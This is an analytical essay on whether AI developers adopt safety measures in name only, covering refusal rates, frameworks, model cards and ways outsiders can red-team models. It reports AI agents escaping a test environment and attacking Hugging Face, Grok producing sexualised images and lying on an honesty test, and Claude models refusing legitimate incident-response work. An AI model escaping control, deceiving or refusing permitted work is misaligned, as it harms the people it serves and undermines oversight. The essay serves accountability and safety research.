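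This is better than only saying that Mistral used some technique, because the post gives a number, names the three public test sets behind it and compares the model with four competitors. Reinforcement learning is the only training method it credits with improvements, and those were in coding and defensive security. It attributes the refusals to "built-in guardrails".

The improvement in safety is small, though. The refusal rate rose from about 95% in the preview version to about 97% in the final one, while the score on a test of coding agents rose from 28% to 41%. "Alongside" makes these sound more alike than they are. (A model that already refuses 95% of requests has little room to improve on this measure, so the fault lies partly with the test.)

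Customers also can't safely assume that a refusal rate from one test will hold in another. Mistral reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 51% of the same requests, whereas the model refused all of FAR.AI's until the testers applied pressure. Mistral's figure also covers only cyberattacks, so a hospital or university can't infer anything from it about biological weapons.

Mistral's claim is narrow and somewhat overstated, but it has some substance. It would be closer to a deliberate attempt to mislead if Mistral knew that the refusals failed under pressure and advertised the 96.6% figure anyway.

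Safety in this sense is also only a small part of Mistral's case for why businesses should trust it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, suggested that someone could adjust a Chinese model to leak a company's secrets, and that future export controls might affect such models. He said the most common request from customers in regulated industries was "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. In June 2026, an American export order had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

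Some customers want fewer refusals. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude models in their response, but the models refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. Stock used the same point to sell open models for cyber defence, and Mistral promises in its launch post that there will be no "unnecessary refusals" on legitimate security work. A developer selling to these customers has a commercial reason to claim good judgement about which requests to refuse, but not necessarily to claim strong safeguards.

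### xAI and the public

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had to reassure ordinary users more often than the other followers. In February 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began censoring certain political content, and in May 2025 it made racially charged statements. Both times xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It published Grok's prompts and promised to keep them up to date.

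xAI largely kept this promise. Of the nine companies in the index, only xAI and Anthropic publish their system prompts. By June 2026 xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025, which could mean that it had lost interest or that the prompts had not changed. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for a suspicious instruction, but they still have to trust that Grok is using the published version.

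xAI also did what it had promised at Seoul, and published a risk management framework. The index's reviewers gave it a D for the framework. They complained that no procedure connects a breach of its thresholds to the decision about releasing a model, so the thresholds do not really bind the company. The model card for Grok 4.1 has a similar gap. It reports safety tests but does not place the model in a risk tier, as Meta did with Muse Spark. A reader can see Grok's scores but can't tell which scores would have stopped the release.

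On paper, xAI has taken the third of the four steps, testing, but it has not shown that it takes the fourth. It received a D- for risk assessment, which is better than Mistral's F. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, where it could have described one.

In the best-known failure of Grok's safeguards, around the start of 2026, users of X, xAI's social network, had Grok alter photographs of real women to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation in January, citing reports that some of the images showed children, and the European Commission opened one later that month. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Musk said that he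 knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company fixes the problem at once when someone tricks Grok.

The scandal is strong evidence of weak safeguards, since anyone designing an image editor for a social network should expect this kind of abuse. It is weaker evidence that safety claims were used as cover, because a framework written for the Seoul commitments deals with severe risks, such as weapons, and includes few commitments about photographs. Musk's statement that Grok refuses illegal requests is more relevant, because he made it to reassure the public about a safeguard that was in question. Regulators with access to X's records can check whether the statement was true and what the company knew at the time.

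There is little sign that xAI has used safety claims to avoid regulation. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, when Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. When xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code, it said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. The institute nevertheless lists xAI among the companies whose commercial conduct and position on legislation contradict their leaders' public reassurances. Its evidence gives little support for including xAI. It records no public stance from the company on most of the laws it covers, and it quotes Musk warning that AI "could kill us all".

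### Does the reassurance work?

None of these cases shows that a safety claim changed anyone's beliefs. Sales figures can't show this either, because a customer may choose Mistral Large 4 for other reasons, such as wanting a European supplier, a low price or a model that nobody can switch off.

An experiment could separate these reasons. Researchers could show several hundred buyers the same description of a model, plus one randomly chosen sentence saying that the developer used constitutional training, that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests, or something unrelated to safety. They could then ask how much each buyer trusts the model and, more usefully, offer a safety report and count how many buyers open it. If the sentence about training raised trust and made buyers less likely to open the report, that would suggest that naming a technique can discourage scrutiny even when the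 developer doesn't intend it to.

The Seoul pledges of 2024 did not stop legislators in California and New York from passing laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that American AI companies are still "less regulated than restaurants". He may be right, and without the pledges the laws might have been stricter or come sooner. But the companies also lobbied, and legislators worried about losing jobs and about competition with China, so it is hard to say how much difference the pledges made.

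### What would prove intent

AlgoSoc's opinion piece gives an example of clear intent from another industry. When tests at the Peanut Corporation of America found salmonella, its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest the peanuts until they got a negative result. The company also reused old negative results to hide new positive ones. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. The contamination alone could have resulted from carelessness, but the order to retest showed that Parnell knew about the problem and chose to hide it.

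The equivalent at an AI company might be a message telling engineers to rerun a safety test until the model passes, a decision to skip a biological weapons test so that there would be no "known risk" to disclose, or a draft submission to a regulator in which someone has deleted the failures and kept the sentence about RLHF. All of these would be in internal records. Finished model cards, launch posts and signed declarations look much the same whether or not their writers were sincere.

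Employees are the most likely source of such records. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover discrepancies between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not select that option for its policy. But a policy may not be enough to make people speak, and the index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The companies that publish least about their testing also seem to give insiders few safe ways to contradict them. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised to offer their own confidential channels. These could help employees at Mistral, but probably not those at the three Chinese companies.

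Outsiders without access to internal records can still compare what a company tells different audiences. A developer would look suspicious if it described constitutional training to a parliament as a guarantee of safety and to engineers as a way to improve its chatbot's prose. DeepSeek's mention of constitutional AI does not fit this pattern, since it appeared in a technical report written for researchers. Mistral comes closer, because its chief executive questions the evidence for dangers described in pledges the company signed. But he does so in public interviews, and a company that wanted to deceive governments about its commitment would presumably keep such doubts private.

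## Is the charge fair when leading developers also fall short?

A follower accused of adopting safety techniques in name only can point out that the leaders have also published conclusions their evidence didn't support and withdrawn promises. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test far more than most followers. But a standard that nobody meets may be the wrong one, and an accusation that helps the largest companies sell their products deserves some suspicion.

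### What the leaders' test reports left out

In 2025 the three leading laboratories published dangerous-capability evaluations that were supposed to show why particular models were safe to release. The scores often looked alarming, and the companies mostly didn't explain why they found them reassuring.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was becoming too easy to be useful, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion.

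Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous.

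Elicitation was also poor in some cases. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so better elicitation raised the score ten times as much as the new model did. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. The lower scores greatly understated what a determined user could do with these models.

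Outsiders could find these faults only because the companies had published the scores. They can't check DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3 for the same faults, because the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for either. If critics only counted known faults, the most secretive company would look best. It is fairer to ask every company whether it tested for a given danger, how hard it tried, and what result would have changed its plans. In 2025 the leaders could usually show that they had tested, but they said too little about how hard they tried and often nothing about what result would have changed their plans.

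This defence of the leaders has limits. A long report with an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than publishing nothing, because officials may rely on it. A developer also has to make public claims about safety before it can use them as cover, and the leaders make many more of these claims than DeepSeek or Alibaba, so they have more opportunities to do this.

The leading developers also differ from one another. Later in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with xAI, began saying that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, so they now had to show that their safeguards worked. OpenAI and especially Anthropic published fairly good evidence about their filters, while Google DeepMind published almost none.

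### Promises to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version matched levels of capability to required protections and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds public goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

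By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had recorded similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers have released. If it does, OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers.

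Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And no company could achieve some of the strictest protections alone, such as keeping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

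Competition was another reason. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them when it could have let the promise quietly lapse. According to Semafor, a board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to the company "tying" itself "to the mast". But a unilateral promise like the old one is useful only if it binds the company even when competitors carry on. A company such as Alibaba, which never promised to pause, can reasonably ask how much better it is to make that promise and then withdraw it.

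Anthropic's argument also makes the followers' conduct matter more. The company warns in its policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If so, every follower that releases a capable model with little testing gives the leaders another reason to relax their rules. The followers can then cite the relaxed rules in their defence.

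Weaker safety promises haven't always led to less cautious decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September 2026 it scrapped the release of a new Astra model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Few followers have given outsiders comparable evidence that a safety concern changed a decision, though Moonshot did when it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

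### The Midas Project's allegation

Also in September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating a California law that requires it to follow its own published rules. Forlini (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk tiers for any of them.

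OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had in fact assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework.

This reply is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. In July, OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so the company had little reason to think the danger was remote. On the other hand, OpenAI published its rating of Astra as "critical" for cyberattacks, its highest level, which a company that only wanted to look safe would not have done. OpenAI may have been running two overlapping sets of rules and neglecting one. Even then, a company that other developers are supposed to imitate would have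 failed to practice its own policy.

The Midas Project had made an earlier allegation in February about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune (2026), that its rules required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", and a company that interprets ambiguous rules it wrote itself has a lot of room to decide in its own favour.

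California has made a more serious accusation in a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI made a false claim about safety, which is worse than anything the public evidence shows about DeepSeek or Alibaba.

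Critics have also used other companies' published rules against them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI committed in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This excuse is weak because coding models often act with less supervision than chatbots. The same article reports that some users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of the model's predecessor.

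Critics could make these complaints about OpenAI, Google and xAI because all three had published specific commitments. Mistral hasn't published a framework, so critics can fault it for that omission but can't yet accuse it of breaking one.

### Can open weights replace a safety report?

Followers that release their weights can argue that these are more useful to disclose than a report. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral complained that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open-source work. Mistral argued that businesses can add the safety controls they need to an open model. It also called independently examined models a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

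This argument has considerable merit. Someone who reads a fifty-page safety report has to trust the company's description of its own tests, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run an open model and see what it does. The tester doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly change the model during testing or withhold the results. Z.ai published nothing about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but CAISI could still test them on its own servers.

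The leaders' outside testing looks less independent by comparison. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers, and that OpenAI completed some external testing only after its staff had been using a model widely for some time.

Mistral is probably right that one part of the index is unfavourable to open models. One indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users), which is very hard for a model that anyone can download. But Mistral could release weights and still publish a framework and test whether its models help with biological weapons. OpenAI tested what people could do by retraining gpt-oss, and still released the weights.

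Access also helps only if somebody uses it. Thorough testing needs skilled people and expensive computers, and Mistral's models have had much less of it than the Chinese ones. Customers may be wrong to assume that someone has checked Mistral Large 4 just because anyone could.

Even good testing may come too late. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release. If CAISI had found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Z.ai could have published a safer version but could not have recalled the copies already on other people's computers. The developer of a closed model can switch it off to stop a mistake from continuing, although some mistakes still can't be undone, as Hugging Face discovered.

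Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 suggests a compromise, because the American and British institutes published their hacking tests before the weights were due. Followers could routinely offer a new model as a service first and agree beforehand which results would delay the weights. The developer would lose a few weeks, but outsiders would keep most of the benefits of an open model and have some chance to prevent a disaster.

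But an outsider who discovers from the weights that a model's safeguards fail under pressure still can't tell whether the developer knew this and released the model anyway. Open weights, though good evidence about a model, are therefore rather poor evidence of whether its developer adopted a safety technique in name only.

### Who gains from the accusation?

The leading developers have a commercial interest in being seen as the only ones who take safety seriously. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reports that American companies are increasingly turning to cheaper Chinese models. A buyer who doubts these models' safety claims has a reason to keep paying more for an American one.

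The leaders may also gain from rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its biggest companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. If mandatory tests cost $3 million for each model, testing one model would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 3% at a company with $100 million. The large company could therefore support strict tests sincerely and still benefit from the burden they place on its smaller competitors.

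In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen a safety law it had once opposed, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) questioned whether that was its only motive. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would discipline developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than through official approval.

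Large companies would find it harder to use liability to their advantage, since they would have no approval process to dominate. But liability works mainly after the harm has occurred, and no start-up could pay for the damage from an epidemic. It also does little about a developer in another country whose model people have already downloaded.

Uljan Sharka, the chief executive of Domyn, goes much further than Sacks. The EU chose Domyn to build a European open-source model, and investors recently valued the company at $2 billion. In an interview with VandeHei (2026), *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, Sharka accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying. He said that the technology had plateaued, that the two companies had trained their models to behave in frightening ways, and that talk of doom was meant to prop up their valuations before they sold shares to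 the public. He said it would also buy them time to build something that matched the hype. He described AI systems as "digital books" that do what people tell them to.

The two companies replied that their fears were real and came from private tests and from models Sharka had never seen. VandeHei points out that Sharka sells a competing product, so he has at least as much reason to dismiss the danger as they do to exaggerate it.

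Sharka is wrong about the plateau. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. UK AISI, which isn't seeking investors, found that the best open models were approaching similar ability. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit Sharka's account either. It is unlikely to have impressed investors, since OpenAI said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face and now faces a lawsuit from its home state.

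He has a better point about evidence. "We have seen things you haven't" should not be enough from OpenAI, since nobody would accept it from DeepSeek. If the leaders want people to believe that unreleased models are dangerous, they need to let outsiders test those models and publish the results.

Leading developers have an interest in this charge, so it is worth checking who produced the evidence against followers. Much of it came from FAR.AI, UK AISI and the Future of Life Institute, which don't sell AI models. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, but its reviewers also severely criticised the leaders. An accusation by OpenAI against a Chinese competitor, without a test that others could repeat, would deserve much less weight.

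### Is a half-kept promise better than none?

Some adoption does reduce risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals broke down when FAR.AI tried to get around them, but many people who ask a chatbot for something terrible on impulse won't know how to do that or won't bother. Refusing their requests still makes a model safer.

Partial testing is riskier, because other people may rely on the result. Meta once used weak elicitation in some cyber evaluations and concluded that its model had no dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the evaluations with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests didn't justify it. If the model had been stronger, the same method could have falsely reassured people.

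Scholars of corporate social responsibility (CSR) have debated for years whether it is bad for a company's actions to fall short of its public promises. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that it is not necessarily bad. Announcing an ideal that the company doesn't yet live up to can itself encourage improvement, because talking about a goal is one way an organisation comes to pursue it.

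Interviews give this some support. According to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*, Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States and found that public statements led to action inside companies and made it easier for outsiders to hold the companies to account. One executive called such a statement a "commitment device". But people who make these statements for a living are likely to think well of them, so the interviews are better evidence of how a promise might work than of how often promises do work.

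Anthropic's scaling policy is a stronger example, because it changed what several companies did even though it turned out to be less binding than it looked. The company says it developed filters for chemical and biological weapons because it needed them to meet the policy's standard, and that it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and legislators in several places later drew on the same ideas. Anthropic is judging its own work here, but the filters exist and the laws have passed.

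There is also plenty of evidence that hollow policies can last a long time. The charity study by Bromley and colleagues found strategic plans that went unused, and Mistral and Z.ai didn't publish the frameworks they promised at Seoul. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) suggests how promising talk can go wrong. Managers who try to persuade themselves and their staff with fine words attract attention at first. If they keep repeating the words while practice stays the same, the tension between the two grows and people inside the company stop caring. The article is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how common this is.

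Whether a safety promise binds a company seems to depend partly on how precisely the company words it. A general promise to "prioritise safety" gives critics very little to check, whereas xAI's 50% limit on lying embarrassed the company within a week. OpenAI's risk tiers gave the Midas Project something to look for in each system card, and California is now using OpenAI's public assurances against it in court.

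The case for aspirational talk is therefore a poor defence of a company that merely cites RLHF. "We used RLHF" describes something the company has already done, so it leaves the company nothing to live up to and makes no promise that others can check a year later. A follower that wants credit for good intentions should say what it will test, and by when.

### A standard for every developer

A developer's obligations to the public should depend on what its model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new simulated networks, so Moonshot should answer the same questions about hacking as Anthropic. It should tell people what it tested, how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities, and what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

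Such a standard would address much of the worry about incumbents. The leaders would usually face each new danger first and have to work out how to test for it. Followers could then copy the tests at a fraction of the original cost, as they already copy the training methods. Small companies with modest models would have very few duties. If the same duties applied to everyone at a given level of capability, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer cite less careful competitors as a reason to relax their own rules.

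The leading developers have accepted part of this in principle. By July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the American government's role. DeepSeek and Alibaba have little reason to trust an American-led body, and Mistral might not either, so testers from several countries would need to share the work.

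The same standard, applied today, would require OpenAI to publish the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and would require Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish their first dangerous-capability results for any model strong enough to need them.

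## How can outsiders tell from documents and from the model itself?

Most outsiders have to judge a developer by what it publishes and how its models behave. A developer that wants to look careful can copy some of this evidence from leading developers in an afternoon, but would need months of real testing to produce the rest. Customers, journalists and officials therefore need to know which evidence a careless developer could easily copy.

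### Costly signals

Employers have a similar problem, because they can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that a degree distinguishes able applicants only if they can earn it with less money, time or effort than others. If everyone needed the same amount, able and less able applicants would make the same choice about getting a degree, and employers would learn nothing from it.

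In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't study if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and more productive workers do if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when $1 < y^* < 2$. The employer can then identify every worker correctly, even though the education in this example makes nobody more productive.

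Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gave a more general version of the condition. Applied to AI, a sign separates careful developers from careless ones only if

$$\text{cost to a careful developer} < \text{benefit of being trusted} < \text{cost to a careless developer}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety brings in $5 million in extra sales. Publishing detailed weapons tests costs a careful developer $1 million, because it has already run the tests and mainly needs to write them up. It would cost a careless developer $8 million to hire testers, delay its release and perhaps admit to an alarming result, so only the careful developer publishes. Writing "we used RLHF" costs either company almost nothing, so both do it.

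Raising the standard further doesn't always help. In Spence's example, the employer learns no more from an education requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the more productive workers have to spend more to meet the higher one. Likewise, a customer only needs a model card that a careless developer would find too expensive to write, not the longest one possible.

*Undermining Mental Proof* lists other uses of this theory, such as explaining corporate responsibility programmes and what start-ups disclose to investors. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies it to AI developers. Rosenstock asks how easily a company could send a signal without doing the work behind it. She also warns that a company may not be able to afford an expensive signal and still compete. A small follower that doesn't commission a million-dollar trial may therefore be short of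 money rather than careless.

Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but an AI developer may release several models a year. This helps outsiders, because a false claim that is easy to make can still hurt the developer's later sales if someone checks it and customers remember the result.

Delaying a release is stronger evidence that a developer takes safety seriously than citing a technique, because the developer gives up more. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. A developer indifferent to misuse would have less reason to give its rivals two weeks. But two weeks is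 short, and Z.ai was also telling customers that its model was excellent at hacking, which would be good publicity even for a careless company. The delay would be stronger evidence if Z.ai published what it found and what result would have made it wait longer.

### How much should a sign change an outsider's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If an outsider starts with even odds that a developer is careful, the probability after seeing a sign is

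$$P(\text{careful}\mid\text{sign}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the share of careful developers that show the sign and $b$ is the share of careless ones that do. The shares in this table are invented.

| What the outsider sees | Careful developers | Careless developers | Probability that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We use RLHF" | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Detailed tests with an unfavourable result | 60% | 6% | 91% |
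| No such tests | 40% | 94% | 30% |

The claim about RLHF barely changes the outsider's 50% estimate, because almost every developer makes it. Careful developers are ten times as likely as careless ones to publish detailed tests with an unfavourable result, so finding such tests multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by ten. The bad result matters because a careless company can publish a good score on an easy test, but has little reason to publish a bad score. DeepSeek's appendix on R1, in which its own model came last, is this kind of evidence.

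Silence is a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than disclosure. It divides the odds that a developer is careful by only about 2.4, since four in ten careful developers in the example also publish nothing of this kind, perhaps because their lawyers object or their regulator receives the results privately.

Silence is even weaker evidence where hardly anyone publishes. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. If 7% of careful developers and 0.7% of careless ones publish detailed tests with an unfavourable result, an even mix of the two groups would publish at about the rate SemiAnalysis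 found. These shares are also invented. Under them, publication still raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 91%, but silence lowers it only to 48%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds, so two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the company. If an outsider starts out thinking that only one follower in five is careful, the 60% and 6% in the table give a 71% probability that a company is careful if it discloses, and 10% if it stays silent.

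Outsiders can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Two independent signs that each multiply the odds of genuine adoption by ten would raise its probability from 50% to 99%. But a developer that copies a leading developer's model-card template gets a dozen impressive headings at once, and these should count as a single sign that took little effort to produce.

### Six questions for a model card

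A reader of a model card can ask six questions, in this order. Did the developer test the version it released? How hard did it try to bring out dangerous abilities? Who ran the tests? What score would have been too high? What went wrong? What did the developer decide as a result?

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one weakens the answers that follow. For example, if the developer tested a different version of the model, even excellent elicitation may not show what users can do with the released version. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety evaluations but described the changes in its documentation. Testing the final version would have been more reassuring, but with the documentation readers can at least judge whether the changes mattered.

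The question about thresholds is the easiest to overlook. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the decision a test is meant to inform. Testers should then identify who might cause harm and how, work out which ability would make the critical difference, and set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. Experts should be able to agree whether a model has crossed that threshold, and they should debate where to set it before they see the results.

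The main example is a software developer who works at a power station or similar facility and wants to attack it. This person can already program, so the model's general programming skill matters less than whether it could help them move from one computer to another inside the network. A suitable threshold might be doing this without standard security software detecting it. A model card could list twenty coding scores without showing whether the model meets that threshold.

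The next table applies the six questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1, using the institute's summaries of their model cards.

| Question | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released version tested? | Yes | Not stated |
| Elicitation | Repeated attempts, software tools, versions that refuse less | Versions without safeguards |
| Testers | OpenAI and outside organisations, including SecureBio and CAISI | xAI, with no outside tester listed |
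| Threshold | Numerical limits set in advance for some biology tests | No risk tier; comparisons with people and other models |
| Unfavourable results | Beat the baseline on some biology tests; slightly more misaligned than earlier models | More deception and manipulation |
| Decision | Rated "High" but below "Critical" for biology and hacking | None linked to the results |

A model's test score is much more useful when readers can compare it with experts' scores, as they can for one of OpenAI's biology tests. The test has three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts wrote down. OpenAI also gave it to 12 people with PhDs and reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

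Grok 4.1's model card has little detail, but it does show that xAI removed the safeguards before testing for dangerous abilities, as a competent tester should. xAI also disclosed that deception and manipulation had increased. The institute's summaries for DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 contain no answers to any of the six questions.

Even a full card can have weak answers. The institute found no evaluation of manipulation in GPT-5.5's card, and no mention of a controlled trial with human participants since GPT-5's card. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic admitted it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it required protections at least as strong as those for a model that had. That is a sensible way to act on an uncertain result. But Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace its senior researchers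 rested partly on one official's judgement of how staff were using it, which outsiders can't check.

A developer can also give good answers to all six questions without having done good work. It can choose easy tests, or set a threshold so high that no model will reach it. Readers can make this harder by checking the card against dated copies of the company's safety framework to see whether the threshold existed before the results. They can't easily detect an invented result, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

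### Four tests of the model itself

Outsiders can rely less on the developer's word if they test the model themselves. A useful first test is to change the stated purpose of a request but keep the task the same. A tester might ask three times for an attack on a particular program, once for a theft, once for an authorised security check, and once with no reason given. If the model refuses only when the user mentions theft, its refusals depend on the wording. The tester should also include harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a frozen program, to see whether the model refuses anything that sounds bad.

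Existing results for GLM-5.2 don't show how much a stated purpose changes its answers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model's safeguards performed unevenly in CAISI's tests, where they allowed help with developing exploits, and that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it. To measure the effect of a stated purpose, testers need matched requests.

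A developer could do well on matched requests by training its model to refuse everything to do with hacking. The harmless requests would expose this, because the model would refuse many of them too.

Outsiders can test successive versions of a model to see whether the developer fixes reported problems. This is easier with open weights, because testers can keep the old version and run every version with the same settings and number of attempts. With a closed model, the developer may withdraw the old version or change the filters around it.

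A developer may fix only the attacks it has seen. Testers can check for this by reporting half of their successful attacks and keeping the other half secret. Suppose the reported attacks succeed 60% of the time on the old version of the model and 5% on the new one. If the success rate of the secret attacks falls from 60% to 10%, the developer has probably fixed the underlying weakness. If it falls only to 55%, the developer has probably trained the model on the reported attacks and little else.

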